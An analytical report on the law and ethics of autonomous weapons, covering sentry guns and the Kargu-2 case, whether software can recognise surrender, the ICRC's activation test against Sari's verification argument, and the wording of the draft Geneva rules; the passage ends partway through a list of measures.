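Harpy and Brimstone can kill people, but their target profiles describe radars and vehicles. The ICRC observes that armed forces now use autonomous weapons against objects, not directly against people. Anti-personnel mines are the long-standing exception, and most countries have banned them. Public debate about profiles of people has centred on South Korea's sentry guns and the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, which may have hunted soldiers in Libya.

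### Guns that detect a human being

A sentry gun is a turret that watches an area and tracks anyone who enters it. SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) found only three models. Samsung completed the SGR-A1 in 2006, the Israeli company Rafael completed the Sentry Tech in 2007, and the South Korean company DODAAM completed the Super aEgis II in 2010. South Korea had retired the SGR-A1 by 2017. Israel used the Sentry Tech along its border with Gaza.

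All three guns combine ordinary cameras with infrared ones and recognise people mainly by heat and movement. DODAAM's gun can supposedly lock on to a human-sized target 3 km away by day and 2.2 km away at night. *A Robotic Sentry For Korea's Demilitarized Zone* (Kumagai, 2007) describes software that lets the SGR-A1 tell humans from animals and other objects. However, according to SIPRI, the guns cannot distinguish civilians from military personnel.

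Reportedly, the SGR-A1 could recognise raised arms as a sign of surrender, and the Super aEgis II could detect explosives under a person's clothing. DODAAM was also working on software to tell friends from enemies by their uniforms.

Military Periscope's *SGR-1 sentry robot* describes a much cruder rule for the demilitarised zone (DMZ) between the two Koreas. The system treats anyone who enters as an enemy, then tries to identify them by voice and an access code. Since few civilians go there, the rule would often be right. But a North Korean soldier crossing to defect would also match it and would not know the code.

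It is unclear whether the guns ever stood in the zone. SIPRI says they did not, because the 1953 armistice prohibits weapons there, but it also cites a 2010 Stars and Stripes article headlined "Machine gun-toting robots deployed on DMZ". Both accounts could be right if the guns stood just south of the zone.

### Who decides to fire

Reports also conflict on whether the SGR-A1 could fire by itself. According to the legal affairs site Lawfare, Samsung denied that it could. In 2007 the company insisted that a person had to engage a key before pressing the fire button, and in 2010 a spokesman said the robots could not fire automatically at people they detected. Lawfare describes the question as unresolved, because neither Samsung nor South Korea could have admitted to an autonomous mode if one existed.

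SIPRI's account supports the denials. When the gun detected someone, it alerted an operator, who took control, warned the person through a loudspeaker and decided whether to shoot. Each gun reportedly needed an operator and a commander. If this account is correct, the SGR-A1 was not an autonomous weapon, because a person authorised each strike.

The Super aEgis II certainly could have been one. DODAAM designed it to carry out the whole sequence by itself, including a spoken warning. Prospective customers worried that it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company introduced three modes. In the first, an operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then give the command to shoot. In the second, an operator supervises the gun and can override it. In the third, nobody supervises it in real time.

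DODAAM said that all its customers had chosen the mode with the password. The customers reportedly include Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which use the gun to guard air bases and other important sites. This suggests that even buyers with a fixed perimeter to defend did not trust a profile of people. But the only evidence of their choice is DODAAM's own statement, and a customer could presumably change the setting.

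### What the UN panel wrote about Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small loitering munition made by the Turkish company STM. In 2020, Turkey was supporting Libya's government in Tripoli against the forces of Khalifa Haftar. A UN panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo described the fighting in a March 2021 report (S/2021/229).

Paragraph 63 covers the government offensive that began in March 2020. The panel wrote that Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" and other loitering munitions. It added that the autonomous weapons had been programmed to attack without a data link to the operator, which it called "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". Some news reports in spring 2021 said this may have been the first time a drone had attacked people on its own.

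The paragraph does not establish that. The word "or" leaves open which attacks, if any, the Kargu-2 made. The panel did not give a date or place for any Kargu-2 strike, or name anyone killed in one. It described how the weapons were programmed, but not which mode anyone used in a particular attack. The targets included convoys, so a drone that searched by itself may have had a target profile for vehicles.

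It is also uncertain whether the panel's description of the programming applies mainly to the Kargu-2. The panel's list of arms supplied to the Tripoli side also includes the Harpy, which finds radars without a data link. In the next paragraph of its report, the panel credited combat drones and autonomous weapons with defeating Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems, which use radar. The Harpy would fit that description at least as well as the Kargu-2.

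STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, told Nikkei Asia in June 2021 that the Kargu-2 could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. The company had an interest in saying so, and its advertising had promoted the drone's image processing and machine learning for use against moving targets, though those features could also help an operator find a target or keep the drone locked on to it. The panel's evidence shows that the Kargu-2 reached Libya but does not show that one ever selected a human target.

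More recent cases do not supply the missing evidence. The Russian drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 was reportedly searching for something like a propane tank, and the single Swiss report of a Ukrainian "test" that killed Russian soldiers is not enough to show that the drones in that test had a profile of people.

### Two soldiers with rifles

A tank remains a military objective when it is parked or retreating, or when its crew is asleep. A person's legal status depends much more on what they are doing and why. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Soldiers gain protection when they are *hors de combat* (out of the fight) because they have surrendered, been captured or been left defenceless by wounds or sickness. They keep it as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape.

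The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If the thief wants to sell them for personal gain, the law still protects him from attack. If he is taking them to help the enemy, he may be a lawful target during the theft. A camera could record the same movements in both cases.

Maya Brehm, in *Targeting people*, a 2019 policy note for Article 36, argues that detecting a firearm would not be enough to make someone a target, even combined with their clothing, gestures, height and location. A farmer may carry a rifle to guard livestock. When fighters wear no uniform, telling them from civilians depends on recognising their intentions, as Human Rights Watch points out in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025).

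Surrender is especially difficult because it can happen quickly. The ICRC compares a soldier laying down a weapon and raising his hands with one preparing to shoulder a weapon and attack. The two could look alike in sensor data.

Suppose two soldiers each start with a rifle across the chest. The first bends his knees, puts the rifle on the ground and lifts his empty hands. The second lowers his rifle as he drops to one knee, then brings it up to his shoulder. For the first second, a sensor would detect much the same thing in both cases, a warm body getting shorter and a long object moving down. Both men then raise their arms, but only the second raises a rifle, and at long range in poor light the rifle may cover only a few pixels. A gun that fires in the first second cannot distinguish the two men. If it waits until the third second, it may be able to, but the kneeling soldier may already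 have fired.

States have no agreed gesture for surrender either. France and Belgium, among other states, treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk. A wounded soldier may lie still, wave his arms in pain or crawl towards the enemy for medical help, which could look like an advance.

Human soldiers also misread signs of surrender, and some kill people who they know have surrendered. But a soldier can shout a question, or notice that a person's comrades have already given up. Engineers could add some of this context to a learned profile, but the ICRC doubts that any general profile could cover the open-ended range of signals. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which using autonomous weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. It also warns that swarms unable to recognise surrender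 could leave no survivors. This might violate the ban on denial of quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

The errors may also be more common for some groups than for others. Human Rights Watch cites a test of three commercial programs that classified people's gender from their faces. Their error rates for light-skinned men were never above 0.8 per cent, but for darker-skinned women they were more than 20 per cent in one program and more than 34 per cent in the other two. These figures do not predict a weapon's error rate, because the programs are old and did not judge military status, but they show that a program can have a low average error rate and still perform very poorly for one group.

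Autonomous weapons might put young men at greater risk, because software trained on military records could learn to treat men as fighters. Automated Decision Research's *Targeting people and digital dehumanisation* (2023) cites a UN expert's concern that a weapon might be unable to tell whether a disabled person's assistive device was a threat.

### When the match is correct

These arguments are all about hitting the wrong people. Brehm separates them from the objection that the way a weapon targets people can be wrong even if they are lawful targets. Moyes argues that a weapon using a profile of people reduces them to data points and then kills them merely as "producers or possessors of certain sensor-identifiable characteristics". Automated Decision Research calls this "digital dehumanisation".

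Human Rights Watch bases its version of the objection on human dignity. It argues that whoever takes a life must be able to understand what that life is worth, which a machine cannot do, and that machines cannot feel the compassion that sometimes stops people from killing. It holds that this objection would remain even if the weapon made no errors.

Brehm puts more weight on the choice of whether to attack. The law permits an attack on an enemy soldier but does not require it, so someone with a soldier in their sights can still let him go. A commander who activates a weapon whose target profile describes people gives up that choice before knowing who will be struck.

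Ordinary weapons make the dignity argument harder to defend. An artillery crew often kills people it never sees or considers as individuals. If killing is acceptable only when someone has weighed the worth of each victim, much of conventional warfare is unacceptable too. Moyes avoids this difficulty by objecting specifically to profiles that identify people, not to every weapon that harms them. But a missile that matches a tank to its target profile kills the crew just as automatically. Brehm accepts that many of her objections also apply to weapons aimed at objects, though she thinks these may be justifiable in limited circumstances. The distinction between people and objects is therefore easier to defend as a practical legal rule than as a moral boundary.

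The two arguments would lead to different conclusions if software became better than soldiers at recognising surrender. The concern about hitting the wrong people would then favour the software. Supporters of the dignity argument would still want a ban, even though they would have to accept some deaths that the software could have prevented, and no experiment can settle whether they would be right.

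The ICRC's legal paper bases its proposed ban on the first argument and leaves the ethical one aside. Austria and Palestine have proposed similar bans in the Geneva talks.

### Does existing law already solve the problem?

Some governments, including Russia's, have argued that existing law is sufficient. It already prohibits attacks on civilians and on soldiers who have surrendered, so a commander may not use a weapon where it would hit them. On this view, a ban would add nothing there and would rule out lawful uses elsewhere.

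This is a good answer to the claim that the law does not cover such weapons, but it is less convincing as practical guidance because governments disagree about what the law requires here. Moyes notes that they have not explicitly agreed even that civilians must be kept out of the area where a weapon with a profile of people is active. The law also does not expressly forbid using a person's age or sex to identify combatants in a war between states, although he thinks such markers alone would not meet the legal requirements. Rules about who may be attacked also do not address the objection that targeting people by sensor is wrong in itself.

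### Emptying the area

Another reply is to keep civilians away. SIPRI reports the argument that a fully autonomous sentry gun would be lawful in places, such as the DMZ, where nobody could reasonably expect civilians and the use of force would be proportionate. A guarded fence would prevent many false matches.

Brehm objects that people inside such a zone may then have to show that they are not targets, when the attacker should have to show that they are. The access code in the DMZ is a clear example, because refugees and lost children do not know it.

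Moyes points out that clearing an area of all civilians still leaves the problem of surrender. Suppose ten enemy soldiers enter a fenced strip covered by a gun that fires at any human. At first all ten are lawful targets, so the crude profile produces no false matches. The first burst badly wounds three of them, and two others throw down their rifles. All ten are still warm and so still match the profile, but the gun's own fire has raised the share of them who are legally protected from zero to half.

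A limit of one burst per activation would help, because someone would have to look at the scene before activating the gun again. It would not protect a soldier who was already coming to surrender when the gun first fired.

### A machine that can afford to wait

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots could behave better than frightened soldiers because they do not need to protect themselves. A robot that is unsure about a target can hold its fire, and at worst the army loses a machine. The 2003 Patriot shootdown of the Tornado gives this argument some support, since the crew fired partly because they believed a missile was about to kill them.

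But waiting helps only if the weapon can distinguish surrender from attack. Waiting can also endanger the people the gun is guarding, such as soldiers in a barracks.

A remotely operated gun has the same advantage, since its operator is not in danger either. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its remotely controlled drones and ground robots. Arkin's argument therefore mainly supports keeping soldiers out of danger, not removing the person who decides. It supports autonomy only where the operator cannot stay connected to the weapon, and there the software would have to judge by itself when to stop waiting.

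### Profiles of what must not be struck

Arkin also proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check each planned strike against encoded rules and block unlawful ones. Brehm criticises this as a promise of future technology that treats legal judgement as a calculation. If reports that the SGR-A1 recognises raised arms are right, a simpler version already exists, because the gun has a profile of someone it should not shoot.

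Moyes writes the general form as "Target profile is x, unless the proximity of y or z", where x might be a human shape and y a red cross. Designers would also have to define proximity. The weapon becomes harder to predict because a commander would need to understand how all these profiles work together.

Such a condition could still save many lives. Suppose 100 soldiers try to surrender to guns that recognise 95 per cent of people as human. Without a profile of surrender, the guns would fire at 95 of them. If the guns also recognised 90 per cent of surrenders and held their fire in those cases, they would fire at 9.5 soldiers on average, assuming the two kinds of error are independent.

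The main objection, as with a red cross on a vehicle, is that the person in front of the weapon has to give the right sign. An unconscious soldier cannot raise his arms, and neither can a woman carrying a child. Human Rights Watch, discussing police use, adds that someone facing a machine may not know how to behave, and that the machine might wrongly classify their fear as a threat. Enemy fighters could also fake surrender in order to attack. This is already illegal, but if it worked often, users would be tempted to switch the condition off.

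Wider use of the guns could cancel out the benefit. If 1,000 soldiers tried to surrender to the guns instead of 100, the guns would again fire at about 95 of them.

Moyes suggests a rule that would prevent this. Under it, users judging whether an attack is lawful would not assume that the weapon will recognise and spare civilians. The same rule could cover surrendering soldiers. Commanders would then use the guns only where the attack would be lawful without the safeguard, so the safeguard could reduce harm without justifying more attacks. Very few places would qualify for a gun that fires at people, because its use would have to be lawful even if the gun never recognised a surrender.

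## The Red Cross proposal to judge every possible strike at activation

Moyes would have users judge an attack as if the weapon's safeguards did not work. The ICRC proposes a wider test for all autonomous weapons. Before activating one, the user would have to be satisfied that every strike it could make would be lawful, no matter who or what triggered the strike. The ICRC derives this test from existing law and proposes treaty limits that would make the test possible to meet. Sari agrees that the law applies in full, but thinks activation is the wrong time to make many of these judgements.

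### Why the ICRC chooses activation

The ICRC argues that people must determine whether an attack is lawful, and must answer for that decision, because states and armed groups can act only through people and the rule of precautions addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". It accepts that machines can carry out technical tasks, but not that they can decide whether an object is a military objective.

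By definition, an autonomous weapon can strike without further human action once it is activated. If only a person can make the legal judgement, that person has to make it by the time the weapon is activated.

Most of the relevant rules govern "attacks", so the ICRC also has to say when an attack begins. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". That definition does not settle whether the violence starts when someone switches the weapon on or when its sensors react to something. The ICRC chooses activation, and it treats each strike on a separate person or object as its own attack. A weapon that hits six vehicles is therefore used in six attacks, all of which began when it was activated. The ICRC finds support in Amended Protocol II, which applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment soldiers lay a mine.

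Sari cites legal work that considers whether an attack starts later than activation, either when the weapon identifies a possible target or when it selects one. On either view, the attack would begin when no person was deciding anything. That is a good reason to prefer activation as the starting point, but only to those who already believe that people should make the legal judgements.

When activating the weapon, the user does not know which objects will match the target profile. The ICRC therefore requires an assessment of every strike that could happen in the area while the weapon is active. Since each strike is a separate attack, five lawful strikes on tanks would not make a sixth strike on a bus lawful.

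### Changes the user has to foresee

The assessment has to cover "all reasonably foreseeable and relevant changes in circumstances" before the strike. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions, which can be a military objective only while it carries soldiers.

For example, an army might use a lorry from 6 to 8 a.m., after which its owner uses it to deliver flour. An enemy commander wants to activate a weapon from 7 to 10 a.m. with a target profile that fits the lorry. A strike at 7.30 could be lawful, but a strike at 9.30 would hit a civilian vehicle. Because the lorry's return to its owner is foreseeable, the commander is not allowed to activate the weapon for the whole period.

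Ending the search at 8 a.m. would help only if the commander knew the timetable and no similar lorries were in the area. The ICRC warns separately that a weapon meant for utility trucks used by soldiers could easily strike similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

A change can be foreseeable even if nobody knows that it will happen. If a town is under bombardment, a commander should expect families to leave by the nearest road, but could not be expected to foresee an airliner making an emergency landing on it. The ICRC does not say how likely a change has to be before the user must allow for it, and the answer partly depends on how long the weapon stays active. A commander might reasonably disregard a 2 per cent chance that a civilian vehicle will enter an area in the next hour. But if the hourly chance stays the same, the chance over 24 hours is 1 − 0.98²⁴, or about 38 per cent.

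No user could meet the test if it demanded certainty. In places the ICRC writes that users must "ensure" that all possible strikes comply with the law. Governments negotiating Additional Protocol I in the 1970s considered a draft under which attackers "shall ensure" that their targets were military objectives. According to Sari, they rejected this as unrealistic and settled on a duty to do everything feasible. Elsewhere the ICRC asks only that users be able to predict a weapon's effects with "a reasonable degree of certainty". This standard is easier to defend, but it does not specify how much risk of a false match a user may accept.

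### How the limits follow

A person can assess every possible strike only if the possibilities are few and fairly similar. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty to impose a combination of limits on any autonomous weapon it does not ban.

- The weapon may strike only military objectives by nature, because their legal status is likely to stay the same until the strike. A hotel may be a military objective while troops are staying there, and a bridge when enemy forces are about to cross it, but either can lose that status within hours.
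- The area and duration must be limited, which leaves fewer places and times to assess and fewer changes to foresee.
- The number of strikes must be limited too. Each one is another attack, and earlier strikes may have changed the scene by bringing rescuers to it, for example.
- No civilians or civilian objects may be present. This largely removes the need to weigh harm to them against the military advantage.
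- A person must be able to supervise the weapon, intervene in time and switch it off, as far as this is feasible.

No single limit would be enough. A very small area could still contain a bus station, and a tank can drive into a village within minutes.

The ICRC believes existing law already rules out some uses. It considers an attack indiscriminate if a commander sends a weapon after troop carriers where civilian vehicles can reasonably be expected to match the target profile, or if the commander does not know what else could match it. But governments disagree about what existing law requires, and the ICRC wants a treaty partly to settle this.

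Several strikes can sometimes share a military purpose. The ICRC accepts that a force sending loitering munitions against the radars of one air-defence system may judge the advantage of each strike in light of the whole attack. But the attack must have defined limits. A commander could not justify harm to civilians today by citing the advantage other strikes might bring over the next month.

### Calling off an attack

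Users can fulfil their duty to cancel an unlawful attack only while they are receiving information about it. The ICRC therefore wants designers to let people monitor an autonomous weapon and deactivate it in time. Where this is not possible, the weapon needs a mechanism that destroys or neutralises it, and a backup that deactivates it once it no longer serves the purpose for which it was launched. A timer is a weak substitute for supervision because it cannot respond to changes during the search, such as the arrival of a bus.

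The ICRC also rejects the idea that a weapon's speed excuses its user from taking precautions. If another weapon would feasibly allow someone to intervene or warn civilians, the law may require the attacker to use that one instead. This requirement could easily rule out an autonomous drone where a remotely piloted one would work, but it would seldom rule out a missile defence system, because a slower weapon could not intercept the missiles.

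Attackers cannot stop many ordinary attacks after launch either. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, gives the example of a shell fired from a gun, and argues that the attacker must keep applying the law until launch. That makes sense for a shell that lands within a minute or so. But if a drone searches for eight hours after launch, this rule would free the attacker from that duty for almost the whole attack.

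But Jensen says that autonomous weapons, unlike shells, must be able to cancel an attack in response to evidence from outside or from their own sensors. Harpy partly meets this requirement, since it breaks off its dive if the radar stops transmitting.

### The four parts of verification

Sari's objection depends on what it means to verify a target. He divides this duty into four parts, which require attackers to gather information, assess its reliability, classify the target under the law, and confirm that the object they are about to strike is the one they classified.

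The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a shorter version of his argument published in August, illustrates the last part with mobile rocket launchers. These are military objectives by nature, but someone or something still has to establish that the particular vehicle a sensor has detected is a rocket launcher and not an ice-cream van.

Sari finds support for this in the wording of Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which requires attackers to verify "the objectives to be attacked", not a category of objectives. He also cites the trial of Pavle Strugar over the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik. The court looked for credible intelligence about the specific target, found none, and did not accept a bare assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls.

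If he is right, nobody can complete the verification when activating an autonomous weapon, because there is no particular object to confirm yet. The same applies to the rule that an attacker choosing between targets of similar military value must pick the one it can attack with the least danger to civilians, because the user cannot compare targets that nobody has found.

Sari also doubts that the ICRC can separate technical tasks from legal ones. A weapon that compares a signal with its target profile is gathering and assessing information, and both are parts of a legal duty. The Lieber Institute article adds that the ICRC itself requires attackers to keep checking their information during an attack, where feasible. If the attack begins at activation, that checking has to happen afterwards, and Sari says that the machine does it in a weapon that selects its own targets.

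He then argues that if people must make every legal determination before activation, as the ICRC assumes, no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful, because one of those determinations is impossible until later. A few legal scholars accept this conclusion, but the ICRC does not, since it proposes to ban only some of these weapons and restrict the rest.

### Harpy and a weapon that seeks two types of vehicle

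Sari compares Harpy with an imagined weapon, modelled on SPICE-250, that searches an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns whose positions are unknown at launch. In both cases people decide beforehand how the law classifies each type of target, but the imagined weapon carries out more of the remaining tasks than Harpy does.

| Part of verification | Harpy | Weapon seeking two types of vehicle |
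|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People compile the library of radar signals, and the drone detects emissions | People supply example images, and the weapon searches for vehicles |
| Assessing reliability | People decide how close a match must be, and the drone applies that standard | People set a threshold, and the weapon applies it to learned features |
| Classifying in law | People do this for hostile radars before launch | People do this for both types of vehicle before launch |
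| Confirming the object | The drone does this when it finds a match | The weapon does this at the match and while tracking the vehicle |

The second weapon has no radar signal to go by, so it has to rely on appearance. A tracked digger with its arm lowered might look like a self-propelled gun from above. The weapon also has to keep track of the right vehicle until the strike. If two vehicles pass under a bridge together, it may follow the wrong one when they come out.

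The second weapon may also find several vehicles and have to select among them. People can set an order of priority before launch, such as air-defence systems first. But an order based only on military value would not account for the danger to civilians, so it would not distinguish between an air-defence system in a field and one beside a school.

### Three ways to comply after launch

Sari sees three ways to meet the duties that remain after activation, all with a cost.

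The weapon could return control to a human operator and send them its sensor data. The operator could then examine the actual target and its surroundings, but this requires a working link and takes time. If a radar transmits for 20 seconds and the operator needs a minute to decide, the weapon may lose the signal first. A weapon that waits for approval of each strike is also no longer operating as an autonomous weapon.

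Alternatively, the weapon could make the remaining assessments itself. It may be able to confirm that an object is a tank, but judging proportionality is much harder. Sari reports near-universal agreement that current AI systems cannot make the contextual and value-based judgements this rule requires. Better image recognition would solve only part of the problem, because the weapon would also need information about how much the target mattered to the commander's plans at that moment.

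Finally, designers could program the weapon to disengage whenever an attack would require a judgement it could not make. A drone might, for example, abandon any target with people nearby. This approach requires the least judgement from the machine but makes it much less useful. The proportionality rule also covers damage to civilian property, so the drone would have to spare a radar next to an empty barn too. An enemy who learned this could park every radar beside a building. The drone would also need sensors that could detect the people and the barn, which Harpy's radio receiver cannot do.

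Sari argues that commanders cannot choose freely between these options, because they must do everything feasible to verify a target. If people could do part of the verification more reliably than the machine, people should do that part, other things being equal. But he would let a machine do all of it if the machine were reliable enough and the military disadvantage of involving people far outweighed the added protection.

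### A reply on the ICRC's behalf

The ICRC could give a good answer. The version below is this report's own, built from the ICRC's premises, and does not appear in the ICRC's paper.

Attackers have to confirm which object they are striking so that they know the strike is lawful. Sometimes a person can know this without knowing which object will be struck. For example, if observers have watched a closed valley all night and it contains only enemy tanks, the commander has good grounds to believe that anything there that could match the target profile before noon is a lawful target. The commander can therefore judge that striking any of the tanks is lawful before the weapon selects one.

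On this account, an autonomous weapon is lawful when its user can justify such a general judgement, and the ICRC's limits roughly describe when that is possible. People can also retain the duty to keep checking, because the observers can go on watching the valley and the commander can stop the weapon if a bus appears.

The reply is strongest where the weapon has the fewest other objects to tell apart from its targets. If the valley also contains a farm lorry, the general judgement is true only if the weapon can tell the lorry from a tank, so the software is doing part of the verification, as Sari says. Excluding civilian vehicles does not fully solve this, because some armoured ambulances, which the law protects, have the same chassis as troop carriers. If the ICRC answered that tests of the profile give the commander reasonable certainty, it would be relying on a machine to help establish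 that a strike is lawful, which is close to Sari's position.

The ICRC and Sari would probably agree about a search for tanks in an empty desert, but they would disagree about a road with occasional civilian traffic. The ICRC would not allow anyone to activate the weapon there, while Sari could allow it if the weapon reliably recognised civilians and held its fire. Better software would therefore permit much wider use on his view than on the ICRC's.

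Governments could still adopt the ICRC's limits even if Sari is right about Article 57. A treaty can prohibit what existing law permits, and governments may prefer limits on area and duration, which commanders can follow, over a rule that depends on claims about software.

### Whether Article 57 requires a person

Jensen goes further and argues that Article 57 does not require any human judgement in targeting decisions. He reads the article as prescribing an analysis, which a machine may carry out if it can do so properly. In his view, the standard should be the best possible application of the law, even if no human could achieve it. He quotes a 2019 speech in which Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's chief lawyer, said there was "nothing intrinsically valuable about manually operating a weapon system".

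When Jensen wrote, governments disagreed about whether the law requires some human control over the selection of targets. Germany and Greece supported the view that it does. Jensen takes the disagreement as evidence that no such requirement exists yet.

Jensen is right that no sentence in Article 57 requires a human to carry out each step personally. But the governments that adopted it in 1977 had little reason to include such a requirement, because they could hardly have imagined a machine doing the analysis. Its absence is therefore weak evidence that they would have allowed a machine to do it. Jensen also accepts that machines could not yet match human judgement, so his argument does not show that any particular weapon was good enough.

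Jensen reads "those who plan or decide" broadly to include commanders who send the weapon into battle, and he extends responsibility to the people who develop, review and approve it. He concludes that this leaves no gap in accountability. But each of these people may have done their own part properly without anyone having judged whether the weapon should be active at a particular place and time. The ICRC's test would at least make the user responsible for that judgement.

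### How old a judgement can be

A 2021 SIPRI report, which Sari cites, left open how far in advance someone may make the legal assessments, how long they remain valid after activation, and whether anyone has to keep them up to date while the weapon is running.

The ICRC says attackers must collect and analyse information up to the launch of an attack and, as far as feasible, during it. According to Sari, the Danish and Norwegian military manuals similarly say that putting an object on an approved target list does not complete its verification, because the intelligence behind it has to stay current. The British manual gives the example of a headquarters that stops being a military objective when the formation using it moves elsewhere.

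None of these sources sets a limit in hours, and a single figure would make little sense. A judgement that only warships are in a remote stretch of sea may hold for a day, while one about traffic at a crossroads may be out of date in five minutes. A more useful rule would be to end the weapon's active period before the first foreseeable change that could make a strike unlawful. If a market opens at 8 a.m., a search that was acceptable at 6 a.m. should end before the traders start to arrive. A commander who cannot say when the first such change might come has little basis for choosing a duration.

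### Ordinary strikes that commanders approve weeks ahead

Armed forces also approve ordinary strikes long before they happen. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof 2018) describes NATO's six-phase procedure, drawing on military documents, fieldwork and conversations with more than fifty practitioners. Commanders set objectives, staff develop a list of targets for the commander's approval, and specialists match weapons to the targets and estimate the harm to civilians. The commander then assigns the targets to units, which plan and carry out the attacks, and staff assess the results.

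Work on one target can take months. To attack an oil refinery, for instance, planners need to understand how it works, because hitting the wrong part could start a huge fire. Ekelhof reports that such analysis should ideally begin in peacetime. Sari notes that headquarters gives formal legal approval based on a file about the target, and may also do so days or weeks before the strike.

If a commander can approve a bunker this week for a strike next week, it may seem odd to object when another approves "any tank in this valley" for the next three hours, since the second judgement is made much closer to any strike.

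The important difference is that the first approval is for a particular bunker, so analysts know what to watch. If a family moves in, somebody may notice and take the bunker off the target list. Ekelhof describes target development as continuous for this reason, and the unit that carries out the attack repeats many of the checks in more detail. NATO doctrine also requires a final positive identification just before the attack. With an autonomous weapon, people can keep watching the area, but they do not know which tank the weapon will strike, and nobody has to make the final identification.

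Harm is also easier to estimate when the target is at one known place. The situation at a bunker can change during the hour a cruise missile takes to reach it, but planners need to consider only that place around the time of impact. If a drone spends eight hours searching for a radar that could be at any of 30 places, they have to consider all 30 over the full eight hours.

Ordinary practice is sometimes less careful than the doctrine. Jensen retells a scenario in which a pilot bombs a target hidden by bad weather. The pilot has not seen it or checked the intelligence, and relies on superiors, the aircraft's computer and the bomb's guidance system. So the last person to act may know very little about the target. But other people have chosen and checked that particular target, which nobody does when an autonomous weapon searches for a type of target. If the target was a lorry, it could have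 driven away since the last check, and the bomb could hit the wrong thing. For mobile targets, an old approval of a specific object may be less reliable than a fresh judgement about an area that observers are watching.

NATO's full procedure is also the wrong comparison for a weapon that defends a ship against missiles. Ekelhof leaves self-defence out of her analysis because it allows no time for elaborate planning. In that situation, the alternative to an automatic gun is a sailor with a few seconds to decide. For other urgent targets, NATO compresses its checks into a much shorter sequence, but an authorised person still approves an attack on the specific object the force has found.

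## The draft Geneva rules and the US directive

Governments meeting in Geneva have argued for years about when a person, rather than a weapon, has chosen a target, because the answer determines which weapons new rules would cover. Their draft rules are not yet binding. The US Department of Defense has had its own policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012. American forces must follow it, but the government is revising it.

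In 2023 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons asked the expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group met for ten days a year from 2024 to 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, turned governments' proposals into the rolling text and kept revising it. The group works by consensus, so any of the convention's 128 parties can block a decision.

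### Identify, select, engage

Governments agree that engaging a target means using force against it, but they have disagreed about which steps before the use of force a weapon must perform by itself to fall under the rules. Sari traces how the wording changed.

| Date | What the weapon does without an operator |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Identification, selection or engagement |
| August 2024 | Identify, select and engage, or support these tasks |
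| November 2024 | Identify and/or select, and engage |
| May 2025 | Select and engage |
| September 2025 | Identify, select and engage, with a definition of identification |
| December 2025 and June 2026 | Identify, select and engage, without the definition |

With "or", the rules cover a weapon that identifies, selects or engages targets by itself, while "and" limits them to weapons that do all three. If people listed the types of vehicle a weapon may attack before launching it, a government that wanted to avoid the "and" version of the rules could argue that people had already identified the targets and the weapon only selected and engaged them. Many delegations preferred "select and engage" in 2025, partly because it left fewer loopholes. Others replied that identification and selection are separate steps in military targeting, and feared that the shorter formula would blur the boundary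 with weapons the group was not discussing.

A narrow reading of "select" could also exclude weapons already in use from the rules. In 2018 Britain suggested that the Phalanx naval gun could detect a target using its controller's parameters, but could not both detect and select one by its own reasoning. On that view, matching a target profile would not count as selecting a target, and few if any existing weapons would fall under the rules.

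The word "identify" was no clearer. Sari finds that it had at least five meanings in the talks: noticing an object, matching it to a profile, recognising one particular target, deciding in advance which types to attack, and classifying an object as a lawful target.

In September 2025 the group discussed a definition of "identify" based on an ICRC proposal. Under it, a weapon would identify a target by scanning its surroundings and matching "a person or object against a pre-determined target profile". This would have settled the argument about the list of vehicles, because a weapon using a profile written by people would still count as identifying targets. The December draft kept the word "identify" but dropped the definition, and dealt with the loophole in a new subparagraph, 1A.

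### A type of target or a specific one

Under the June 2026 version of 1A, the rules cover a weapon even if a person has determined a set of potential targets or their characteristics, but not if the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or group ...".

The second part dates from March 2026, when some delegations worried that the rules would cover ordinary homing missiles. It reversed part of the September 2025 wording, under which the rules would have covered a weapon even if a person had set its targets.

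Suppose scouts find a radar on a hill, and a commander launches a drone that homes in on its signal. The next day the commander launches an identical drone, with the same library of signals, to destroy any radar of that type within 30 km over the next six hours. The ordinary law of war applies to both launches. The draft rules, including their limits on area, duration and number of strikes, would cover only the second, because a person determined the target of the first.

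On 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, in den Bosch recorded the expert group's understanding that a "specific group" of targets is one that personnel have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. The term does not include a class of targets within which the weapon determines what to strike.

The four radars of one air-defence battery would therefore count as a specific group if the commander had identified that battery. But if another unit switches on a radar of the same type nearby, the drones may be unable to tell it from the battery's four. The exclusion depends on what the commander decided. The wording of 1A does not require anything to confine the drones to those four radars, although the risk of a false match depends on whether something does.

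In den Bosch also recorded that whether a weapon meets the definition depends on what it can do, not what it was designed for. Brimstone would qualify because it can search an area by radar, even though crews have usually guided it by laser. Presumably 1A would then exclude the attacks in which a crew picked the vehicle. Mines, which Amended Protocol II already regulates, also strike without a further human decision, but Sari reports that governments in the talks widely treat them as outside the definition.

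### What users would have to do

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft of 18 December, bans the use of autonomous weapons if users cannot anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. For all other uses it calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It does not define the phrase, but lists measures that states "should" take:

- Limit the types of target, duration, area and number of strikes, so that the people responsible can anticipate and control the effects.
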